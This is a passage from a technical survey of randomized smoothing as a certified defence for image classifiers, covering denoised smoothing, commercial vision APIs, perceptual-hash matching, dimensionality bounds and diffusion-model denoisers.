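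The savings in computation were modest. The ImageNet denoiser took about 9 hours on four graphics cards for the MSE stage and another 42 hours for fine-tuning with a ResNet-50. Cohen and colleagues' noise training took three days on four cards of a different type. Each noise level also needs its own denoiser. The main benefits are that the published classifier stays unchanged and that a denoiser trained for one classifier may work with another.

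### When the classifier is hidden

Fine-tuning the denoiser for stability requires gradients through the classifier, which a customer of a commercial service cannot calculate. Salman and colleagues instead trained the denoiser with surrogate classifiers, which handled the same kind of images and whose weights they had. They then placed the denoiser in front of the hidden classifier. This works if different classifiers rely on similar features of a denoised image.

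On CIFAR-10, one surrogate was enough for a denoiser that was first trained on MSE. A denoiser trained from scratch for stability needed more, and Salman and colleagues used 14. On ImageNet, they treated the ResNet-50 as hidden and used a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34 as the surrogate, with roughly the same results. Both are smaller relatives of the ResNet-50, so this was a fairly easy test of whether a denoiser transfers.

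### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each L2 radius.

| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretrained, denoiser, classifier hidden | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Pretrained, denoiser, classifier visible | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
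| Trained with noise | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% | 34% | 29% |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% with a visible classifier and to 31% with a hidden one, a little under two-thirds of what noise training achieves. The share falls to about a third at radius 1.0 and about a fifth at 1.5.

The shortfall grows because larger radii need more noise. With the 10,000 samples used here, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of at most 0.80, so every certificate at radius 1.0 or above comes from a higher noise level. At those levels, the noise hides much of the image and the denoiser has to fill it in. Without any attack, the smoothed pretrained classifier with 14% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was right on only 38% of images, while the noise-trained classifier with 39% certified accuracy was right on 62%.

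On CIFAR-10, hiding the classifier reduced certified accuracy much more than on ImageNet. With a visible ResNet-110, denoised smoothing certified 41% of images at radius 0.5, close to the 45% for a noise-trained network, but with a hidden one it certified 20%. From radius 0.75 upwards, the hidden classifier's standard accuracy was 21% or less, and its certified accuracy fell from 15% to 10%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would certify 10% of this ten-class dataset at any radius, so these certificates are nearly worthless. The small gap between hidden and visible classifiers on ImageNet is therefore not a reliable indication of how well surrogates work in general.

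Salman and colleagues used two common denoisers, without claiming they were the best, and expected better ones to improve the results. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Free* (2023) confirmed this with publicly available diffusion models, which are image generators that work by removing noise.

### Four commercial vision services

In the harder test of the black-box method, Salman and colleagues applied it to four commercial services whose internals they could not see, Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returned labels ranked by confidence, and the researchers took the top label as its answer.

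They used 100 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with σ = 0.25. The code that Microsoft released for the experiment processes each noisy copy as follows:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the photograph.
2. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Run the denoiser.
4. Save the result as an image file and send it to the service.
5. Record the top label.

Everything after the first step is part of the base classifier, so clipping the values and rounding them for the image file do not weaken the proof.

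To limit the cost, the researchers used only 100 noisy queries per photograph to estimate pA. The commands in Salman (2020), *Certify online Vision API*, use another 20 queries per photograph to pick the class, so testing one denoiser on one service with 100 photographs takes 12,000 queries.

They compared a denoiser trained on MSE, three denoisers fine-tuned on ResNet surrogates of different sizes, and no denoiser. On all four services, both kinds of denoiser certified more photographs than no denoiser did. The fine-tuned denoisers generally did best, although their surrogates had no known connection to the companies' models. This is better evidence of transfer than the ImageNet table, where the surrogates and the hidden classifier were closely related.

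Certified accuracy has a weaker meaning in this experiment than elsewhere. The released code takes the service's own prediction on the clean photograph as the true label, so the results measure the stability of the services' predictions rather than their accuracy. For example, a service that labels a wolf as a dog counts as correct if it keeps doing so under noise.

The small number of queries also limits the radius. With 100 queries at α = 0.001, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.50σ, or about 0.375 at the σ = 0.25 used in this experiment. A label needs at least 66 of the 100 votes to receive any certificate.

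An attacker who spreads a change of 0.375 evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph moves each value by about a quarter of one brightness step out of 255. With 1,000 queries, the cap on the certified radius would still be only about 0.62, and the user pays for every query. Salman and colleagues confirmed that more queries gave larger radii, and called the experiment only a first step. The certificate also applies only to the model that answered the queries, so a customer would have to repeat the process whenever the company changed its model.

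### Perceptual hashes in 2026

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same wrapping to a different decision, whether two images match. A perceptual hash converts an image into a short code so that similar images get similar codes. Online platforms use these hashes to detect re-uploads of harmful or copyrighted images, comparing the code of each new upload with the stored codes of reference images. In these experiments, two images matched if their codes differed in at most 20% of their bits. An attacker tries to alter a known image just enough that it no longer matches.

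Sun and colleagues used the match decision as a two-class base classifier (match or non-match). Their system, DualShield, adds noise to both the reference image and the upload, compares the hashes, and repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise. It returns the more common decision, with the standard certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA). To apply the theorem, they treated the two images as one list of pixel values. The attacker can change only the upload's half of the list, so the L2 size of the change is the same whether measured on the upload or on the pair.

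DualShield has no denoiser. It raises pA by hardening the reference image before the platform publishes it. An optimiser changes each pixel value by up to 16/255 so that noisy copies of the image and its near-duplicates match more reliably. Smoothing needs only the hash's match decisions, but hardening uses the hash's gradients, so hardening suits a platform that runs its own hash better than a customer who can only send queries.

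The experiments covered eight existing hashes, with 300 pairs of matching images for each. With σ = 0.10 and 5,000 samples, smoothing alone gave a mean certified radius of 0.252, and adding hardening raised it to 0.299. With smoothing and hardening together, every hash kept a certified match on all 300 pairs at radius 0.2. With smoothing alone, NeuralHash kept one on only 51.3% of pairs. C-PDNA, a hash trained specifically for deterministic verification, already had a certified radius of 0.297. Smoothing and hardening gave the other hashes about the same radius without retraining.

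The near-identical radii are little help in comparing the hashes. With these settings, a unanimous vote certifies the largest possible radius, 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes had exactly this mean radius. Practically every vote was unanimous, so a test with more noise might have certified larger radii or revealed differences between the hashes.

Sun and colleagues also attacked the system with changes far larger than the certificates cover. The three L2 limits ranged from 40, more than 130 times the certified radius, to 180. Averaged over the eight hashes and three limits, an attacker who knew the hash and the defence succeeded 98.6% of the time against the original hashes, 43.8% with smoothing, and 11.8% with smoothing and hardening. At the limit of 180, the attack still beat the fully defended SimDINO hash 98.3% of the time, though changes of that size visibly damage the image. The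 description of the attack does not mention averaging the gradient over draws of noise, as Athalye and colleagues did, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

The hash C-PDQ had the maximum certified radius, but its certificate has no practical value because, at the threshold used, it also matched 100% of unrelated image pairs. A matcher that accepts every pair is easy to certify because its output never changes. For six of the other hashes, the false match rate was at most 0.3%.

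Sun and colleagues describe the changes made by hardening as imperceptible, but their own examples show visible differences in texture for two of the hashes. Hardening also made some simple edits much more likely to evade SSCD, another of the hashes. Cropping an image to 90% of its width and height evaded the original hash 2% of the time, the smoothed hash 35% and the smoothed and hardened hash 79%. The certificate covers only small changes added to the pixel values, so it doesn't protect against an uploader who crops the image.

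## 2020–2026: proofs that certified radii stay small, and attempts around them

Several groups proved that randomized smoothing protects large images poorly against L-infinity attacks, at least when the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise. Many researchers had expected it to work against these attacks after Cohen and colleagues proved their L2 certificate in 2019.

### From an L2 radius to an L-infinity limit

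If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the L2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. It equals ε√d when every value changes by ε. A certificate with L2 radius R therefore covers all L-infinity changes up to R/√d.

A 224-by-224 colour photograph has d = 150,528 pixel values, so √d is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of 0.5/388 to every pixel value, or about 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step. Covering changes of 4/255 to every pixel value requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0. With 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 6.1 only if the noise level is at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

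The per-value guarantee shrinks less for smaller images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55, so the same L2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 2.3/255 in every value.

The top-class probability, pA, cannot certify an L-infinity radius larger than R/√d, where d is the number of input values. An attacker allowed to change every value by slightly more than R/√d can leave the L2 ball of radius R, and pA cannot certify any change outside that ball. A better L-infinity certificate therefore needs a different kind of noise or more information about the base classifier.

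### Other kinds of noise

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, examined the first option. They considered the whole family of Lp norms, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p). This is the L2 norm at p = 2, and it approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. They assumed that the noise on each pixel value is independent, comes from the same continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, and is symmetric around zero. They also assumed that the certificate uses only pA and the runner-up's probability pB, with pA at least one half. The largest Lp radius that anyone can then certify is at most

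σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2−1/p)) × (1/√(1−pA) + 1/√pB).

For Lp norms with p above 2, the limit on the certified radius shrinks as the image grows. For L-infinity, it shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The L-infinity certificate converted from Gaussian smoothing's L2 certificate shrinks at the same rate.

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which partly cancels, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, so an ε of σ/√d moves it by a full standard deviation. With many pixels, the noise in the sum approaches a bell curve whatever the distribution of the noise on each pixel, so changing that distribution gains little.

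With two classes and pA = 0.99, the bound allows an L-infinity radius of at most 7.07σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 2.33σ/√d, so replacing it could at most triple the radius. To certify a radius of 4/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph, Gaussian noise would need σ of about 2.6, and any other noise of this type would need at least 0.86. Kumar and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for nearly unanimous votes, which applies to a family of noise distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace. At pA = 0.999, this bound limits the radius to about 3.4 times what Gaussian noise certifies.

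The bound depends on pA, so another noise distribution could still help if it made the base classifier more accurate. Kumar and colleagues retrained the network on CIFAR-10 for several distributions and found that pA depended on the noise level and hardly at all on the distribution's shape. Some shapes are much worse than Gaussian. If the noise is uniform between two limits, the L-infinity radius is below 2√3·σ/d, or 0.003/255 for σ = 0.5 on the 224-by-224 photograph.

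*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) identifies the best shape of noise for each norm, where shape means the surfaces on which all noise vectors are equally likely. For Gaussian noise, these are spheres. The theorem covers inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. For these inputs, the best shape is a sphere against L2 attacks and a cube against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Against L-infinity attacks, it is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from but that a sphere approximates well.

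Only the L1 result led to large gains. On ImageNet, uniform noise in a cube certified 49% of images at an L1 radius of 1.0 and 25% at a radius of 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise. Against L2 attacks, several other distributions with spherical surfaces came close to Gaussian noise but did not beat it.

### A limit for any noise

Yang and colleagues also proved a limit that doesn't require independent noise on each pixel. The noise distribution can even change arbitrarily from one input to the next. They imposed two conditions:

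- **Robustness.** If any base classifier gives a class a probability of at least 1/2 + s at one input, that class keeps at least half the vote at every input within distance ε.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has probabilities at the two inputs that differ by at least ℓ. Without this condition, the noise could be so strong that no classifier could tell the two inputs apart.

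When s is small compared with ℓ, the radius ε of noise that meets both conditions is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)). For L-infinity, this limit is again proportional to 1/√d. For L2 and L1 it is a constant, so the radius cannot grow with image size. Gaussian noise already matches these rates.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. This map must give nearby images similar distributions for robustness and distant images different distributions for accuracy. A known result in geometry limits how well any such map can preserve distances, and for the L-infinity norm the unavoidable distortion grows as √d.

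Yang and colleagues stated the theorem for two classes. It also applies to the usual multi-class certificates, because these consider only the top two classes and bound each separately. The theorem leaves open whether a method that uses all the classes together could do better.

A third result from 2020, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, concerns the size of the noise rather than the radius. According to Yang and colleagues, it shows that any noise that protects against Lp attacks with p above 2 must, under mild conditions, be large in individual pixel values. They consider this only indirect evidence that the problem is hard, because it doesn't limit the accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

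### Do larger images make up for it?

Larger images stay recognisable under more noise, as Cohen and colleagues had argued. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without lowering pA, this growth cancels the division by √d, and the L-infinity radius stays the same at every image size.

The impossibility theorems do not contradict this. The bound of Kumar and colleagues grows with σ. The accuracy condition of Yang and colleagues is stricter than classifying an enlarged photograph requires. It requires that some classifier can still tell apart, under noise, two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, because their L-infinity distance is 1. Noise that grows with √d hides a single pixel, but a classifier that only has to recognise a dog in an enlarged photograph can average over many pixels.

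Whether σ can grow with resolution therefore depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images at 8, 16 and 32 pixels across, with σ = 0.12. The median certified radius increased with resolution, even for Lp norms with p above 2. They considered the test artificial because people generally use high-resolution photographs for tasks that need the extra detail. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median L2 radius grew little, so the radii for higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

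That comparison kept σ fixed, but the argument of Cohen and colleagues is about raising it. Their results allow a rough check using the best σ for each radius. They certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 1.0 and 19% of ImageNet images at 2.0. The radius was twice as large on ImageNet, but it would have been seven times as large if noise tolerance had grown with √d. Converted to L-infinity, the radius fell from 4.6/255 to 1.3/255. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, which makes the task harder, so these results do not isolate the effect of image size.

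Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021) proved a bound for the L2 norm itself. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it for any continuous noise distribution symmetric around the origin. The certified L2 radius is below 5r/√d, where r is the radius of a ball that contains almost exactly a share pA of the noise. They conclude that the L2 radius falls as 1/√d.

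This conclusion holds only if the length of the noise stays fixed as the image grows. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so r is about σ√d and the bound is about 5σ at every image size. CERTIFY already returns up to 3.8σ with 100,000 samples. At a fixed noise level, the theorem implies that the L2 radius can't rise far above what smoothing already achieves, but not that it shrinks as images grow.

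### The hidden cost of more noise

Given all these limits, the main way to certify a larger radius is to raise σ. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that this lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images at each noise level and measured accuracy for each of the ten classes. The table also gives the mean certified radius, first over the correctly classified images and then over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

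| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

As σ increases, the images that are still classified correctly get larger certified radii, but beyond σ = 0.5 so many are no longer classified correctly that the mean radius over all images falls. Accuracy on cats, one of the worst-affected classes, fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1. Some classes are harder to recognise even without noise, but the gap between the best and worst classes widened from about 26 percentage points to 52.

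Mohapatra and colleagues traced the widening gap to the geometry of the decision regions, the sets of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius r and another fills the space outside it. Gaussian noise moves most copies of an input about σ√d away from it. Once σ√d slightly exceeds r, most noisy copies of even the ball's centre land outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class. With r = 1, this happens at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and σ = 0.141 in fifty.

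"Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing" proves that smoothing shrinks any decision region that fits inside a ball once σ is large enough, and that it also shrinks regions inside a sufficiently narrow cone. With two classes, the smoothed version of a region that fits inside the smallest ball around all possible images vanishes once σ reaches about 0.71, whatever the image size. Classifiers trained on noisy images escape this limit if their decision regions extend well beyond the range of valid pixel values, which explains how Cohen and colleagues could still certify many images at σ = 1.

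Without noise training, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network smoothed at σ = 0.5 scored 0% on more than three-quarters of the classes and 98% on one. Noise training enlarges the regions of compact classes, which offsets some of the shrinkage, but the two effects do not cancel. At σ = 0.25, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 48%. At σ = 0.5, using 50 copies lowered it to zero. Mohapatra and colleagues recommended avoiding large noise levels and adapting the training noise to the shape of the data.

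### Learning more than the vote share

The proofs that a radius cannot be larger assume that the certifier knows only how often the base classifier predicts each class under noise. More information would rule out some of the base classifiers consistent with those frequencies, and the worst of the rest may allow a larger radius.

Double sampling does this by running the base classifier on a second set of noisy copies, drawn from a different distribution. This helps in Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where one class occupies only the interval from −0.61 to 0.61. At input 0 with σ = 1, the outside class gets 54% of the votes. The certified radius is only 0.1, because a linear classifier with its boundary 0.1 away would give the same 54%. With a second noise level of 0.3, the outside class would get 4% of the votes from the real classifier but 64% from the linear one, so the second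 measurement rules out the linear classifier that limited the radius.

The certifier can also measure the gradient of the vote share, which is how fast it changes as the input moves. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) credit another group with using this gradient to narrow down the possible base classifiers further. In the example, the gradient at 0 is zero because the interval is symmetric, whereas the linear classifier's gradient would be clearly nonzero.

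Yang and colleagues saw two ways past their theorem. One is to use many statistics of the base classifier's output, and the other is a certificate that uses all the classes together. They point to an earlier algorithm that took the first approach to enlarge the radius, but it was 100 times slower than methods that use only the vote share.

### Splitting or projecting the image

Dual randomized smoothing, by Xia and colleagues, splits an image's pixels into two sub-images. In every two-by-two block, one sub-image gets the two pixels on one diagonal and the other gets the remaining two. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each sub-image, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest total probability across the two.

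An attacker must now divide the change between the sub-images. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the winning class on each. To defeat it, the L2 sizes of the two changes must add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The cheapest way to reach a given sum is to change both equally, which makes the combined L2 norm the sum divided by √2. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

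If both probabilities equal the pA of ordinary smoothing, the radius is √2 times as large. But each classifier sees only half of the pixels, so its probability may be lower. If the two sub-images are identical, ordinary smoothing could average each pair of matching pixels, which reduces the noise by a factor of √2. The split method gets the same image quality and exactly the same radius with a noise level lower by a factor of √2. An ideal classifier would gain nothing from splitting such an image, so gains in practice have to come from real networks that use the redundancy poorly.

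In practice, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet, with networks trained on noisy images. The ImageNet gain amounts to 18 of the 500 images tested. At radius 2.0, Xia and colleagues report 21.0% on ImageNet compared with 0% for ordinary smoothing, but they ran ordinary smoothing only at noise levels up to 0.5, which cannot certify that radius. Cohen and colleagues had reached 19% with ordinary smoothing at σ = 1.

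The largest gains came from adding a published denoiser, but their guarantees are weaker. Xia and colleagues put the two noisy sub-images back together before denoising, so each classifier received information from both halves, but their theorem requires each classifier to depend only on its own half. They argued that an attack on the classifier has little influence on the denoiser, which is an unproven assumption about the attacker. The rise in accuracy from 46.2% to 53.4% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet is therefore not certified in the usual sense.

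Projection removes part of the image space instead of dividing it. The classifier first reduces an image to a small number of fixed components and adds noise only to those, so changes outside them have no effect, however large. The certified set is a long cylinder instead of a ball. Xia and colleagues credit a 2023 method, projected randomized smoothing, with raising the lower bound on the certified volume. A larger volume does not guarantee a larger radius, because an attacker can still put the entire change into the components the classifier keeps.

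### A different noise level for each image

Ordinary smoothing uses the same σ for every input, although an image far from any decision boundary could tolerate more noise than one close to it. Choosing the best σ separately for each test image breaks the proof. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that an image and an attacker's altered version of it get the same σ, but under this scheme they might not. Súkeník and colleagues found that several published methods had made this mistake, so their certificates were invalid.

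They then calculated how far σ may differ between two points. If the original image has noise level σ₀ and the attacked image has a lower level σ₁, no certificate is possible when σ₁/σ₀ is below the value in the table, however close the images are.

| Dataset | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

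The ratios are so close to 1 because a classifier can tell the noise level of a large image. The length of Gaussian noise over 150,000 or more pixel values is almost always within a fraction of a percent of σ√d. A base classifier could measure that length and return one class at σ₀ and another at σ₁, even for the same image, and the value of pA does not rule this out.

Súkeník and colleagues designed a σ that increases with an image's distance from its 20 nearest training images and varies slowly enough for a valid proof. It certified more than a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.50. Differences in standard accuracy could be due to chance, and the gaps between classes stayed about the same. Numerical instability kept them from using it on ImageNet.

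Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the restriction by requiring σ to be constant only near the image they certify. Their method shares its name with that of Xia and colleagues but does not split the image. Two smoothed models work one after the other:

1. The first model, smoothed with a fixed noise level, chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY gives the radius within which this choice cannot change.
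2. The second model classifies the image with the chosen σ, and CERTIFY gives a radius for the class.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

Within that radius, every altered image gets the same σ, so the ordinary proof applies. Each step is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

The ImageNet results below use a published denoiser and classifier. The last two rows involve further training. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate.

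| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, chosen σ | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative improvements over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The 17.1% gain is a rise of 7 percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 still certified more images than their method at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified more at 2.0. The benefit of their method is a single classifier that does reasonably well at all these radii, which helps users who don't know how strong an attack to expect. The L-infinity limit still applies, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues already covers noise that varies with the input.

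### Leaving out impossible images

The certified ball also contains points that are not valid images, because some of their pixel values are below 0 or above 1. An attacker who has to submit an image file cannot use these points. If 1,000 values in a photograph are pure white, the attacker can only darken them or leave them unchanged, so at most one part in 2^1000 of the ball's volume is usable.

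Restricting the certificate to valid images removes nearly all of the volume but doesn't enlarge the radius that pA alone can certify. For any valid image farther away than R, the worst-case linear classifier for that direction has the same pA, and its smoothed version gives a different answer at that image. The restriction can therefore extend the certificate only when combined with more knowledge about the base classifier.

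The restriction does not improve the conversion to L-infinity either. The attacker can still change all 150,528 values by the full 4/255, since a white value can become darker and a black one brighter. This change again has an L2 norm of about 6.1.

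## 2021–2022: diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

In 2020, Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Meanwhile, image generation researchers were training and publishing much larger denoisers.

### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, the developer takes a clean image x, picks a random timestep t from a fixed schedule, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1:

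x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The constant α_t belongs to the diffusion schedule and is unrelated to the failure probability α. It falls from nearly 1 at the earliest timestep, where x_t is almost the clean image, to nearly 0 at the last, where x_t is almost pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t and t. This is equivalent to predicting the clean image x, since x can be computed from x_t and ε. Because t varies during training, one network learns to denoise at every noise level. To generate a new picture, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network hundreds of times, but denoised smoothing needs only the network's ability to denoise.

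### One network for all noise levels

Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, made the first attempt to use such a network for smoothing. The network estimated the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image would most increase its probability. A result from statistics that goes back to 1956 connects the score to denoising. Of all possible denoisers, the one with the smallest mean squared error is

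D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y),

where y is the noisy image, p_σ is the probability density of noisy images at noise level σ, and ∇ log p_σ is the score. The output of this ideal denoiser is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is.

Lee trained the network on 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0 and used it at all of them. The same network also worked with Laplace and uniform noise when it denoised in several steps. Lee placed the network in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 24% at 1.0 and 11% at 1.5. At each radius, this was more than Salman and colleagues had certified with their custom denoisers, but less than with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Lee also claimed an improvement on CIFAR-10, but the network was ahead only at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, level at 0.75 and 1.0,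 and behind at 1.25 and 1.5.

### Match the noise, denoise once, classify, vote

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Free*, which circulated in 2022 and appeared at ICLR in 2023, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues put a published diffusion model in front of a published classifier and trained neither. They say the method needs no new technical ideas. The only step to work out is the conversion between two ways of adding noise.

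Smoothing adds noise δ with standard deviation σ and leaves the image at full strength. A diffusion model expects an image that has been scaled down by √α_t. Multiplying the smoothed image x + δ by √α_t gives √α_t · x plus noise with standard deviation √α_t · σ. For the model to see the kind of input it was trained on, this standard deviation has to equal √(1 − α_t), so

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1 / (1 + σ²).

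Most diffusion models also use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.25 on the usual scale is σ = 0.5 on the model's. This gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The user finds the timestep at which the schedule reaches 0.8 and multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.894. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.894 × 0.5 = 0.447, or √0.2, which matches the model's noise level at that timestep.

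The full procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Convert the pixels to the model's scale and add Gaussian noise.
2. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t for the matching timestep.
3. Run the diffusion model once to predict the noise, and from this calculate an estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with the pretrained classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise thousands of times, count the answers, and calculate the radius with CERTIFY as usual. Halve it to return to the 0-to-1 scale.

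The estimate in step 3 is (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t, where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This simplifies to (x + δ) − σε̂, the noisy image minus the predicted noise scaled by σ. It is Lee's formula with −ε̂/σ as the score. The two methods therefore denoise in the same way, so any difference in their results comes from the networks.

A diffusion schedule has a finite number of timesteps, so none may match σ exactly. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the method, uses the nearest one. The mismatch can make the denoised images worse, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, because the scaling and denoising are both part of the base classifier.

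### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model trained without class labels. Their classifier was BEiT, a 305-million-parameter transformer that labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly without any defence. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They tested the three noise levels from earlier papers, although the same diffusion model could have handled any other level without further training.

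| σ | α_t | Standard accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At the lowest noise level, the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower than undefended BEiT's. At σ = 1.0, it was almost 29 points lower. At each noise level, it was still 16 to 20 points higher than that of the ResNet-50 networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images.

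The next table compares the best result at each radius with earlier work. The second row gives the highest earlier figure at each radius, so it combines results from several methods, all of which trained the classifier for smoothing.

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier method | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
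| Custom denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Lee's score network (2021) | 41% | 24% | 11% | – | – |
| Published diffusion model and BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At radius 0.5, the gain over the best earlier method was 14 points, and at 1.0 it was almost 10. Carlini and colleagues claim to beat every earlier certified defence up to a radius of 2.0, but in their table DRT, a 2021 method for training ensembles of networks, was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the results at those two radii are best read as ties. At 3.0, DRT was 10 points ahead.

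The drop at radius 3.0 occurs partly because the vote must be nearly unanimous. At σ = 1.0, with 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%, at most three votes can go to other classes if an input is to be certified at this radius. If the denoiser turns one noisy copy in a hundred into something the classifier labels differently, the radius cannot exceed 2.33.

### One denoising step or many

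A diffusion model normally generates an image in many steps. Each step predicts the clean image, then blends the prediction with the current noisy image and a little fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy image for the next step. Carlini and colleagues stopped after the first prediction, which saves hundreds of passes through the network for every noisy copy. They found that pretrained classifiers were also more accurate on the one-step images than on images denoised in many steps.

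Their examples at σ = 1.0 show why. The one-step images are blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The many-step images are sharp and realistic, but much of their detail is new and sometimes changes what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues explain that on the first pass, the network already has all the information the noisy image contains about the original, and the fresh noise in each later step can only destroy some of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over the steps.

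The mathematics gives a more exact account. The ideal one-step output is Lee's weighted average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one, and an average of many different images is blurred. Xiao and colleagues proved that the full random process, if the model is exact, instead draws a single clean image, with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

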